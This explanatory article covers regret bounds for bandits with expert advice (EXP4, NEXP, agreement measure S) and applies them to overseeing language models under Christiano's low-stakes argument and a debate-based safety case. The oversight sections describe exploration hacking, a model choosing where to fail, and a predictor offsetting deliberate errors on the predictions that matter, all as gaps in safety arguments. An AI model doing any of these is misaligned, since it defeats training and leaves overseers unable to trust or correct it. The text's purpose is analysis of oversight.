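# Regret bounds for bandits with expert advice that depend on how much the candidate policies agree

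## What is the expert-advice bandit problem, and what does the standard guarantee say?

Bandits with expert advice is a sequential decision-making problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses an output. The learner can consult a fixed set of policies before each choice, and afterwards finds out only how good its own choice was. It aims to do nearly as well over the whole run as the best single policy would have done.

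The problem grew out of the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and sees only the payoff of the arm he pulls. To try an uncertain machine, he must give up a pull on the best one he has found so far. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) added expert advisers and dropped all statistical assumptions about the payoffs, which may follow any sequence, including one that an adversary chose to make the learner do badly. Its motivating case was a sender who picks routes for packets through a network, where how well each route performs changes in ways that no fixed probability distribution describes. The paper's algorithm for this problem, EXP4, is still the usual starting point for new work.

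### One round, and what counts as regret

N is the number of candidate policies, which most papers call experts. K is the number of possible outputs (actions, or arms), and T is the number of rounds (the horizon). Older papers use other letters. For example, *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (McMahan and Streeter, 2009) uses M instead of N and A instead of K.

A round goes like this:

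1. Each candidate i announces a probability distribution πᵢ over the K outputs. A deterministic candidate puts all its probability on one output.
2. The learner looks at all N distributions and draws one output, a, from a distribution of its own.
3. The learner incurs and observes the loss ℓ(a), a number between 0 and 1. The losses of the other K − 1 outputs stay hidden.

"Bandit feedback" refers to the third step. In the easier, full-information version of the problem, the learner sees the loss of every output at the end of the round, including those it did not produce.

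A candidate's loss in a round is the loss it would incur on average if its own distribution decided the output: yᵢ = Σₐ πᵢ(a) ℓ(a). Regret compares totals over all T rounds:

Regret = (expected total loss of the learner) − (total loss of the best single candidate)

The best candidate is the one with the lowest total loss in hindsight. The learner is compared with that one candidate for the whole run, so it does not have to match someone who switches to the right candidate every round. Regret measures the learner's loss only relative to that candidate's. As McMahan and Streeter point out, no algorithm can guarantee a low total loss, since every output in every round might be as bad as possible. If all the candidates do badly, a learner with zero regret does badly too.

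Suppose there are three candidates and four possible outputs, A to D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Loss (hidden in advance) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The candidates' true losses in this round are 0.30, 0.48 and 0.84. With full information, the learner could calculate them. With bandit feedback, a learner that produces B sees only B's loss, 0.6. From this it can work out that candidate 2's loss is between 0.36 and 0.76, but it learns nothing about candidate 1's loss. Output D has the lowest loss, but no candidate proposes it, so missing it adds nothing to the regret.

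### How EXP4 works

Exp4 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation using expert advice". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) presents it as a reduction to the full-information problem. Exp4 runs Hedge, a standard algorithm for that problem, and replaces each unobserved loss Hedge needs with an estimate that is correct on average.

The learner keeps a weight wᵢ on each candidate. The weights sum to 1 and start at 1/N each. Suppose that after some rounds in the example, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

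To pick an output, the learner mixes the candidates' distributions in proportion to their weights, p(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a), and draws from the mixture. Here A has probability 0.6, B and C have 0.2 each, and D has zero. Drawing a candidate by weight and then an output from that candidate is equivalent. Auer and colleagues also mixed in a small amount of the uniform distribution, so that every output had some chance of appearing. Later treatments omit this step, including Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). Any output that some candidate might give already has positive probability in the mixture, and the learner doesn't need to know the losses of the other outputs.

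Next comes the importance-weighted estimate. Having drawn a and seen ℓ(a), the learner gives every candidate the estimated loss

ŷᵢ = πᵢ(a) ℓ(a) / p(a).

If B comes up, ℓ(B)/p(B) is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the three estimates are 0, 1.8 and 0.6. Taken one at a time these are terrible estimates. Candidate 1 gets a zero that it did not earn, and candidate 2 gets a loss above 1, which no real loss can be. Over all the draws that might have happened, though, they come out exactly right:

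| Output drawn | Probability | Estimate, candidate 1 | Estimate, candidate 2 | Estimate, candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Average over draws | | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The bottom row matches the true losses because the average of ŷᵢ is Σₐ p(a) · πᵢ(a) ℓ(a) / p(a), where the p(a) cancels and leaves yᵢ. Dividing by p(a) means that an output that appears one time in five gets five times the weight when it appears.

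The divisor is the probability of the output, which is easy to confuse with the probability of the candidate that the learner sampled. Lecture notes from the University of Washington illustrate the difference with four experts who choose advertisements. Experts 1 and 2 choose the same one, and experts 3 and 4 choose another. The learner samples expert 1 and gets no click. EXP4 assigns the loss to both experts 1 and 2, because assigning it to expert 1 alone would ignore the fact that expert 2 chose the same advertisement.

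Finally, the learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η ŷᵢ), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights so that they again sum to 1. With η = 0.1 and output B, the weights in the example move from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to about 0.53, 0.22 and 0.25. Candidate 2's weight has fallen relative to candidate 3's, although candidate 3 is the worse of the two in this round. Chance errors like this average out only over many rounds, and the regret bound measures how many rounds that takes.

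### Where ln N and K come from

Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of EXP4 is of order √(KT ln N). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey gives a short proof.

Let Ŷᵢ be candidate i's running total of estimated losses, and let W be the sum of exp(−η Ŷᵢ) over all candidates. At the start every total is zero, so W = N. For x ≥ 0 it holds that e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, so a single round multiplies W by at most

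1 − η Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ + (η²/2) Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ².

At the end W is still at least exp(−η Ŷₖ) for any candidate k, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as each of them. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and rearranging gives

Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ ≤ Ŷₖ + (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ².

The left side is the learner's total loss. In the example with B drawn, 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6, which is the loss the learner saw, and the same cancellation happens in general. On the right side, Ŷₖ equals candidate k's true total loss on average. The regret is therefore at most the average of the last two terms.

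That leaves the squares. Since πᵢ(a)² ≤ πᵢ(a) and losses are at most 1, the sum Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ² is at most 1/p(a). The learner draws a with probability p(a), so on average each output contributes at most p(a) · 1/p(a) = 1, and all of them together at most K. Hence

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηKT/2,

and the choice η = √(2 ln N / (KT)) balances the two terms and yields √(2KT ln N). (Readers who look up the theorem in the survey will find N and K swapped in its statement. The proof beneath it gives the form above.)

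The ln N term reflects the need to search among N candidates. The best candidate starts with a weight of only 1/N, and the learner needs evidence in proportion to ln N to raise it above the others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this type of effect with someone who picks an archer for a competition after watching each one shoot once. The more poor archers there are, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bullseye by luck. He adds that the effect depends on more than the number of candidates, because similar ones tend to get lucky together.

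K enters the bound through the variance of the loss estimates. A large η lets the learner move quickly towards good candidates, but it also makes the learner overreact to estimates like the 3.6 in the table, and K caps how large those swings are on average. Slivkins also works through a cruder analysis that uses only the largest value an estimate can take, instead of the average, and gives the weaker rate T^(2/3) (K ln N)^(1/3). Even the cap of K is loose. In the example, with every loss set to 1, the average of Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ² would be 2.2, below the cap of 4, and a sharper variance argument can exploit this gap.

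Under full information, the learner uses the true losses yᵢ, whose squares are at most 1, so the same proof gives a bound of √(2T ln N), which does not depend on K. McMahan and Streeter likewise observe that the learner can then ignore the outputs and run Hedge directly on the candidates. The factor √K in the bandit guarantee arises because the learner sees only one loss per round instead of all K.

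The constant in front depends on the version of the algorithm and how tight the analysis is. It is about 1.41 here, 2.63 in Auer and colleagues' original treatment and 3.46 in Slivkins's textbook. The formula for η requires knowing T in advance. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that using a learning rate that decreases over the rounds removes this requirement but raises the constant to 2.

The standard guarantee bounds expected regret, so the regret in a single run can be higher. Auer and colleagues warn that for EXP3, the same algorithm without advisers, the variance is so large that the regret in one run might reach order T^(3/4). Modified versions fix this, including EXP4.P, which keeps the regret within a constant times √(KT ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

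The other limit concerns candidates that learn from earlier rounds. For these, McMahan and Streeter note, the bound compares the learner with the recommendations a candidate actually made during the run, not with those it would have made had it been in charge from the beginning. In their extreme example, a candidate becomes perfect only if someone follows it exactly for the first several rounds. A learner might never discover this, and the missed reward would not count as regret under the bound.

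### The average guarantee, and when it is empty

Dividing the bound by T turns it into a statement about the average round: the learner's expected loss per round exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(2K ln N / T). This goes to zero as T grows, whatever the losses are. To push it below some tolerance ε, the learner needs

T ≥ 2K ln N / ε².

With 10 outputs, 1,000 candidates and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 13,800 rounds. Increasing the number of candidates to a million only doubles this figure, because ln N doubles, while increasing the number of outputs to 10,000 multiplies it by a thousand.

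Losses lie between 0 and 1, so average regret cannot exceed 1, and a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. The EXP4 bound is at least 1 whenever T is at most 2K ln N. McMahan and Streeter give an example with 10,000 outputs, 1,000 candidates and 100,000 rounds. With the constant of 2.63, the bound is 2.178 per round. The better constant of 1.41 lowers it to about 1.18, which is still uninformative.

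When the horizon T is short, the upper bound is vacuous, and a better proof would not change that. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), who settled the exact worst-case rate in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, note that once T falls below the order of K′ ln(2N/K′), where K′ is the smaller of K and N, every algorithm has regret proportional to T on some sequence of losses and recommendations.

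### Treating each candidate as an arm

K′ appears in that condition because a learner with many outputs and few candidates can treat the candidates, rather than the outputs, as the arms of an ordinary bandit game. In each round it samples a candidate, uses that candidate's output and observes the loss. It then divides the loss by the probability of having sampled that candidate and assigns the result to that candidate alone. The variance calculation is the same as before with candidates in place of outputs, so N replaces K and the bound becomes √(2NT ln N). Audibert and Bubeck showed in 2009 that a different weighting rule removes the logarithm, giving a bound of order √(KT) in the plain bandit problem with K arms, and therefore order √(NT) when the arms are N candidates.

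In McMahan and Streeter's worked example, this fallback lowers the bound from 2.178 to 0.689 per round, which is still weak but no longer vacuous. They found it odd that a method that ignores the content of the recommendations has the better guarantee, since extra information ought to help. EXP4 also did significantly worse than the fallback in their experiments.

Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, describe how a result of Kale from 2014 joins the two regimes. A single algorithm achieves regret of order

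√( min(K, N) · T · (1 + ln(N / min(K, N))) ).

When N is at most K, the bound is of order √(NT), with no logarithmic factor. No algorithm can improve on this order in general, because the problem is an N-armed bandit when the N candidates always propose different outputs.

A large number of outputs therefore never makes the problem harder than the number of candidates does. In the worst case, choosing among ten candidates that write essays is about as hard as choosing among ten slot machines, however many possible essays there are. The problem is hard when both numbers are huge, which can easily happen. A language model with just two acceptable options at each of 100 words has more than 10³⁰ possible answers, and a family of policies with ten adjustable settings and ten values for each has 10¹⁰ members. The logarithm of 10¹⁰ is only 23, so searching among the policies would not by itself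 take many rounds. But min(K, N) is 10¹⁰, so reaching an average regret of 0.1 would take on the order of 10¹² rounds. Neither bound depends on what the candidates recommend, so this figure is the same whether the ten billion policies have nothing in common or differ in one word out of a hundred.

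## Why would regret bounds matter for overseeing a language model?

AI safety researchers are interested in regret bounds because of a proposal for training language models that nobody fully trusts. Under this proposal, an overseer (a person, a panel or another AI system) keeps judging the model's answers after deployment, and the developer keeps retraining the model on those judgements. The model may still answer badly now and then. But if no single answer can do irreparable harm, the model's average performance is what matters, and a regret bound limits how bad that can be.

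### The low-stakes argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Among other things, this requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. If one tries, the developer must have time to retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

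The argument depends on a guarantee that still holds when users' questions change. Christiano's earlier essay *Online Guarantees and AI Control* contrasts two kinds of guarantee. A batch guarantee covers new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. He considers it nearly impossible to use rigorously, since inputs after training normally come from a different distribution. An online guarantee covers any sequence of inputs, as long as the learner keeps receiving feedback. When users move on to new subjects, the model may do badly for a while before it adapts, which does little harm in a low-stakes setting.

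Formally, the goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. Here ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k is the latency, the number of decisions that pass before the developer has trained on the latest data.

A regret bound needs the total damage to be a sum of one-step losses, and Christiano defines those losses so that this holds even though an early mistake can affect everything after it. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the model gives answer y at step t and behaves as an aligned model from then on. If the model gives yₜ where the aligned model would have given yₜ*, the damage from that step is Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). Giving yₜ and behaving well afterwards is the same as behaving well from step t + 1, so Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). Neighbouring terms therefore cancel in the sum over all steps, leaving the gap in utility between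 a fully aligned run and the actual one, which is the total damage.

Suppose that a bad answer causes a loss of at most 1 unit, that retraining lags 10 answers behind, and that the constant hidden by the O notation is 1. After a million answers, the gap is at most 10,000 units, or an average of 0.01 per answer. If one answer could cause a loss of a million units, the same formula would allow an average gap of 10,000 units per answer, which is too large for the bound to offer any protection.

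Christiano does not claim to have such a bound for language models. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, satisfies one if the aligned model is fixed and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the global minimum). Neural networks do not have convex losses, but he expects them to behave similarly, because an optimiser that gets stuck handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, and because any acceptable alignment method must already come with an explanation of why the aligned model is not much harder to find. This argument is heuristic, which is one reason to look at bandit algorithms. The proof for EXP4 needs only a list of candidates and does not require convexity in the network's parameters.

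The loss is the other weak point. Nobody can compute Uₜ, because a decision's effects may take years to appear, so the overseer's judgement has to replace it. Christiano warns that low stakes alone do not make a situation safe. Things can also go wrong over thousands of small steps that people don't understand, and an overseer who scores each one as harmless would record a low average loss throughout.

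### Do safety cases rely on it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote one for a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human, or a model of a human, picks the winner. The debates continue during deployment, covering every action, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps.

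This safety case does rely on online regret. It takes over Christiano's low-stakes condition and his bound, and then allows for the fact that debate training leaves errors in some fraction ε′ of cases. The bound becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

Per decision, the first term shrinks as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′. With the numbers from the earlier example and an ε′ of 1%, the two terms are equal at a million answers. Beyond that point, most of the bound on the loss comes from the errors that debate leaves in place, and a better regret bound would hardly help.

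The last step of the safety case is to argue that effective sabotage requires some number Z of bad actions, and that an agent with a low enough error rate is unlikely to take that many before the next reset. This argument holds only if the agent cannot coordinate its errors across resets.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines, and one major gap they identify concerns exploration. A model might avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which they call exploration hacking. Under bandit feedback, an answer the model never gives produces no loss to learn from. EXP4 draws from every candidate in proportion to its weight, so no candidate can avoid being sampled. A network that generates its own answers doesn't have to sample this way, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the network isn't passing up large rewards,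 and nobody currently knows how to get that evidence reliably.

The argument fails in high-stakes settings. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. It lists as an open problem whether something like online training could work on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. UK AISI's alignment team adds in its research agenda (2025) that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, whereas an advanced model might choose where to fail. *Online Guarantees and AI Control* describes a predictor that repeatedly beats humans on some trivial detail and uses those gains to offset deliberate errors in the few predictions that matter, so that its total score still matches a human's. The low-stakes condition excludes this case by assuming that no small set of predictions matters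 that much.

Some recent work on safety cases does not use regret. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. According to The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the guidelines do not cover deployment and are based on alignment training, containment and monitoring, so a bound on average error is not one of their three main parts.

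### Oversight as a bandit problem

To apply the bounds for expert advice, one has to say what plays each part.

| Bandit problem | Overseen language model |
|---|---|
| What the candidates see before a round | The prompt |
| Output | A whole answer |
| Loss | The overseer's judgement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Candidate policy | A model, or a checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) |
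| K | The number of possible answers |
| N | The number of models or checkpoints |
| T | The number of judged answers |

Treating a language model's whole answer as the output gives each round one choice and one loss, as the theory requires. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the overseer judges the finished answer, and whether a given token was a good choice usually depends on what follows it. A candidate's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The learner can calculate this for every candidate, including those that did not write the answer, and EXP4 needs nothing more from the candidates for its importance-weighted estimates.

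The prompts can change subject at any time, but it matters whether an answer can affect how the overseer judges it. Christiano distinguishes two guarantees. Under the first, the learner does well against scoring rules that are fixed regardless of its answer. Under the second, the scoring rule may depend on the answer, so a learner can also do well by persuading the judge. He considers the first kind easier to obtain and more useful for controlling AI. The standard bandit bounds are closer to the first kind, since they compare every candidate on the same list of losses.

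Regret is measured relative to the best candidate policy, so a safety guarantee also requires showing that at least one candidate does well by the overseer's standards.

### Wei Dai's objection

The number of answers the overseer has to judge depends on how much one answer reveals about the other candidate policies. In *Online Guarantees and AI Control*, regret ranges from logarithmic in the number of candidate policies, if the learner can score them without using them, to linear, if it has to try each one.

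Amplification is Christiano's plan for training a model with feedback from a slower system that calls the same model many times. Christiano had said that the model would satisfy an online guarantee under bandit feedback, even if the overseer judged only a random sample of its outputs. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, questioned this claim in a 2018 online discussion. Dai looked up the regret bound in a survey, 2√(dT log d) for d arms over T rounds, and asked what the arms were. He guessed they were the hypotheses the model competes with. There must be exponentially many of those, so the overseer would have to judge exponentially many outputs before the bound on average regret per round meant anything.

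Christiano replied that Dai's d stood for two different things. The d under the logarithm is the size of the hypothesis class, which is indeed exponential, but its logarithm is manageable. The other d measures how hard exploration is. Informally, he said, it is the number of options one must try at random to be sure of getting a useful signal, and the number of possible outputs is only an upper bound on it. He called EXP4 the simplest algorithm that separates the two quantities, "though it's obviously not a good algorithm for this case". EXP4 keeps a separate weight for every candidate, which is impractical for an exponentially large class. He added that tighter bounds exist in many cases, but that the true value depends on the problem in a complicated way.

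He gave two reasons to hope that exploration would not take exponential time. First, if an expert demonstrates a good option in each round, the learner doesn't have to find one by chance. The difficulty should then depend on something like how accurately the learner imitates the expert rather than on the number of outputs. Second, exploration is tractable in many reinforcement learning problems with very large domains, for complicated reasons.

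Christiano also doubted that the plan needed a provable bound. He thought experiments would be enough, because developers could see whether learning was working and he did not expect adversarial pressure at this point. He considered other parts of his approach much more likely to fail. Dai was surprised, because the talk of guarantees had led him to assume that a proof was necessary. He asked whether an algorithm that only works well in practice might later encounter a hard task, or a change in circumstances that made many tasks harder to learn at once.

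In the notation used here, Dai's formula is the fallback that treats each candidate as an arm, and Christiano's answer is the EXP4 bound. But Christiano gives no formula for the difficulty of exploration. He says only that it is at most K and hopes it is far lower. His remark about adversarial pressure is also less convincing now, because in exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues count among the major gaps in their safety case, a model works against its own exploration. Monitoring the average loss would not reveal this, because the average doesn't include the losses of the answers the model avoids.

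### The number of possible answers

Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, which is a short paragraph. There are 100,000 choices at each of 100 positions, so

K = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

An overseer who had judged a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have judged fewer than 10²⁷. Even with that many judgments and only ten candidate policies, the EXP4 bound on average regret would be about 10²³⁷, although average regret cannot exceed 1.

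The next table gives the number of judged answers needed to guarantee an average regret of 0.1 for two candidate sets. One contains ten models. The other contains every possible setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, so N is about 10 to the power 4.8 billion. The last column assumes full information, meaning that the overseer could score every possible answer to each prompt.

| Candidate set | ln N | EXP4 | Each candidate as an arm | Full information |
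|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models | 2.3 | 5 × 10⁵⁰² | 4,600 | 460 |
| All settings of the network | 11 billion | 2 × 10⁵¹² | more than 10 to the power 4.8 billion | 2 trillion |

With ten models the fallback is usable. For the full network both methods fail, and so does the combined bound, because min(K, N) is still 10⁵⁰⁰. The last column supports Christiano's point about the logarithm. Two trillion judgements are far too many in practice, but that number grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, and the other 500 orders of magnitude come from exploration.

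But nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰ answers are gibberish that no sensible candidate would produce, and many settings of a network's parameters produce almost the same text. If a billion candidates all give the same answer to a prompt, one judgement scores them all, leaving nothing to explore in that round.

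## What changes when distinct recommendations are counted instead of actions?

The K in the EXP4 bound counts every possible output, including those that no candidate would ever give. McMahan and Streeter replaced it with a measure of what the candidates actually recommend. For each output a, let m(a) be the highest probability that any candidate gives it in the current round. The effective number of recommendations is the sum of these values:

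S = Σₐ m(a) = Σₐ maxᵢ πᵢ(a).

Suppose three candidates choose among three outputs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Highest probability, m(a) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Here S = 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. All three outputs are possible, but the candidates agree so closely that together they make little more than one recommendation.

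S is at least 1, because m(a) is at least candidate 1's probability for a, and those probabilities add up to 1. It equals 1 only when all the candidates are identical. S is at most K, because no m(a) exceeds 1. It is also at most N, because m(a) is no larger than the sum of the candidates' probabilities for a, and these sums total N across the outputs.

If every candidate is deterministic, m(a) is 1 for each output that at least one candidate proposes and 0 for the rest, so S is the number of distinct proposals. In the University of Washington example, where four experts split evenly between two advertisements, S is 2. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* that for two candidates that randomise, S − 1 is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they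 give to any one event.

McMahan and Streeter, who worked at Google, had search advertising in mind. A search engine may have a huge number of advertisements and many schemes for picking one, but only a few advertisements suit any particular query. Their example has six advertisements (K = 6) and five schemes (N = 5) that between them pick only two of the advertisements (S = 2).

### Where S enters the proof

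The proof of the EXP4 bound left one quantity to control, the average of Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ², which measures how much the loss estimates swing. Written out, and with every loss at its maximum of 1, this average is

Σₐ Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a)² / p(a).

The standard proof replaces one of the two factors πᵢ(a) with 1. This is wasteful if no candidate gives a more than a small probability. Replacing the factor with m(a) is just as safe, since m(a) is at least as large as every πᵢ(a), and gives

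Σₐ m(a) · [Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a)] / p(a) = Σₐ m(a) = S.

The fraction cancels because p(a) is the weighted mixture Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(a). The rest of the proof goes through with S in place of K. If S is the same in every round, or is an upper limit for all rounds, then

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηST/2,

and η = √(2 ln N / (ST)) gives √(2ST ln N).

In the four-output example used to explain EXP4, the highest probabilities were 1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so S is 2.4. This is close to the average of the squares, 2.2, which the standard proof bounds by 4. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also use S, raised to a power, in their proof of the combined bound, and replace S with min(K, N) only at the last step.

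When S = 1, the bound is √(2T ln N), the same as under full information. One observed loss then says as much about the candidates as a complete list of losses would, at least as far as the bound is concerned. (Identical candidates in fact have zero regret, but S cannot fall below 1 to reflect this, a defect that a later measure, the chi-squared capacity, removes.)

Reaching an average regret of ε now takes 2S ln N / ε² rounds. For the family of ten billion policies, the worst-case bound required on the order of 10¹² rounds to reach an average regret of 0.1. If those policies never propose more than 20 different outputs in a round, about 92,000 rounds are enough. The number of policies affects this bound only through its logarithm, 23. S is thus one way to measure the difficulty of exploration that Christiano described to Dai without giving a formula.

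McMahan and Streeter note that their bound still holds if the candidates recommend an entirely new set of outputs every round, or if somebody relabels all the outputs between rounds. The learner uses the recommendations only to work out which candidates should share the credit or blame for an observed loss, so it never has to learn which outputs are good. This suits language models, because an answer to one prompt seldom answers the next.

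### NEXP and the exploration problem

The proof above is for EXP4 with losses and no added exploration. McMahan and Streeter followed the original treatment of EXP4 and used rewards, which create a difficulty that losses do not.

Suppose only one candidate, with a weight of 0.001, recommends some output, and the learner draws that output and receives a reward of 1. The importance-weighted estimate of the candidate's reward is 1/0.001 = 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner multiplies the candidate's weight by e¹⁰⁰, so the candidate holds nearly all the weight after a single draw. A loss estimate of 1,000 would do much less damage, because it can only shrink a weight that was already tiny.

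The proof has the same asymmetry. The inequality for losses holds however large the estimates are. For rewards the proof uses e^x ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x², which McMahan and Streeter apply for x between 0 and 1. Their learner therefore has to keep every estimate below 1/α, where α is the learning rate. It can do so by giving each output a minimum probability:

p(a) ≥ α m(a).

An output that some candidate recommends with certainty needs a probability of at least α. An output needs at most 0.01α if no candidate gives it more than 1%, and none if no candidate recommends it. The sum of these minimums over all outputs is αS.

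Uniform exploration requires the learner to set aside more probability than NEXP does, McMahan and Streeter's nonuniform exploration algorithm. To give each of the K outputs probability α by exploring evenly, the learner must set aside αK. If it instead follows a candidate chosen at random, it must set aside αN. NEXP needs αS or less.

In each round, NEXP starts from p̃, the mixture that the candidates' current weights imply, and looks for a distribution p that satisfies the minimums while staying as close to p̃ as possible. It does this by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

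- maximise c
- subject to p(a) ≥ α m(a) for every output a,
- p(a) ≥ c · p̃(a) for every output a,
- and Σₐ p(a) = 1.

Every output keeps at least a fraction c of its intended probability. If the mixture already satisfies all the minimums, c is 1 and the learner changes nothing.

The difference between the rules shows at a later stage of the four-output example, when the learner strongly favours candidate 1 and the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With α = 0.05, the minimums are 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.

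| Distribution | A | B | C | D | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture from the weights | 0.984 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 | – |
| Uniform exploration over outputs | 0.837 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.85 |
| Uniform exploration over candidates | 0.906 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Linear program | 0.930 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.95 |

Uniform exploration over outputs picks D in one draw out of twenty, even though no candidate recommends it. The linear program raises the probabilities of B and C only to their minimums and gives the rest to A.

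McMahan and Streeter's method solves the program without general-purpose software. It raises every output probability that is below its minimum to that minimum and scales the others down so that the total is 1 again. If the scaling pushes another probability below its minimum, the method repeats the step. The number of repetitions is at most one more than the number of outputs with positive probability in the mixture.

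### The added expert and the constant

NEXP also adds its own candidate, e₀, which recommends each output with probability m(a)/S, in proportion to the strongest support that output has. In the three-output example at the start of this section, the distribution of e₀ is about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09.

The proof uses e₀ as a simple way to explore. A learner that follows the mixture with probability 1 − αS and e₀ with probability αS assigns every output probability at least αS · m(a)/S = α m(a), the required minimum. So the linear program has a solution whenever αS is at most 1, and c is at least 1 − αS.

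The same candidate, e₀, also makes the bound smaller when rewards are rare. The variance calculation for rewards ends with the sum Σₐ m(a) r(a), where r(a) is the reward. This sum is S times the reward of e₀ in that round, so over the whole run it adds up to S times the total reward of e₀. Since e₀ is on the list of candidates, its total is no larger than the best candidate's total, G. Without this argument, the proof would have to use the number of rounds, T, which can be much larger than G. Adding e₀ to the list only changes N to N + 1 inside the logarithm.

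Putting the pieces together, exploration loses at most αSG, the swings in the estimates add (e − 2)αSG, and the search among candidates adds (ln N)/α. The sum is

Regret ≤ (e − 1)αSG + (ln N)/α,

which is smallest at α = √(ln N / ((e − 1)SG)), where it equals 2√(e − 1) · √(SG ln N). The constant 2√(e − 1) is about 2.62, although the paper prints it as 2.63. The loss-based proof has a constant of 1.41, because it pays nothing for exploration and has a coefficient of 1/2 where this one has e − 1, or about 1.72.

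McMahan and Streeter put the two uniform rules through the same analysis. Exploring uniformly over outputs gives a bound of order √(KG ln N), and exploring uniformly over candidates gives √(NG ln N). (Their theorem prints these two rates the wrong way round, but its proof has them as they are here.)

The best α depends on S and G, which the learner may not know in advance. McMahan and Streeter suggest starting with low guesses, then doubling a guess and restarting whenever the true value exceeds it. This raises the bound by only a constant factor.

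### Rounds with unusual disagreement

The S in NEXP's main bound is the largest value in any round, so one round in which all the candidates disagree raises it to N, even if they agree perfectly in every other round. McMahan and Streeter call this dependence "perhaps unsatisfying" and offer a second theorem to soften it.

The second theorem replaces the maximum with a harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals), on which a few very large values have little effect. The mean is taken over the n rounds with the most disagreement, where n is the total reward of e₀ divided by the maximum S, rounded down. The theorem assumes that this total reward is at least the maximum S.

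Suppose that 1,000 candidates give advice for 100,000 rounds, that S is 1,000 in one round and 2 in all the others, and that e₀ collects a total reward of 50,000. Then n is 50, and the harmonic mean of one value of 1,000 and 49 values of 2 is about 2.04, so a single bad round hardly matters any more. But if S is 1,000 in 50 rounds, which is one in every 2,000, then all 50 values are 1,000, the harmonic mean is also 1,000, and the theorem gives no improvement.

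The theorem as stated also has a gap. McMahan and Streeter only sketch its proof, and the sketch covers the variance but not the regret added by exploring in the bad rounds. In the example with one bad round, the theorem's learning rate is at least 0.0044. The minimum probabilities in that round would then add up to at least 4.4, which is impossible because probabilities must sum to 1. The algorithm would need another rule for such rounds.

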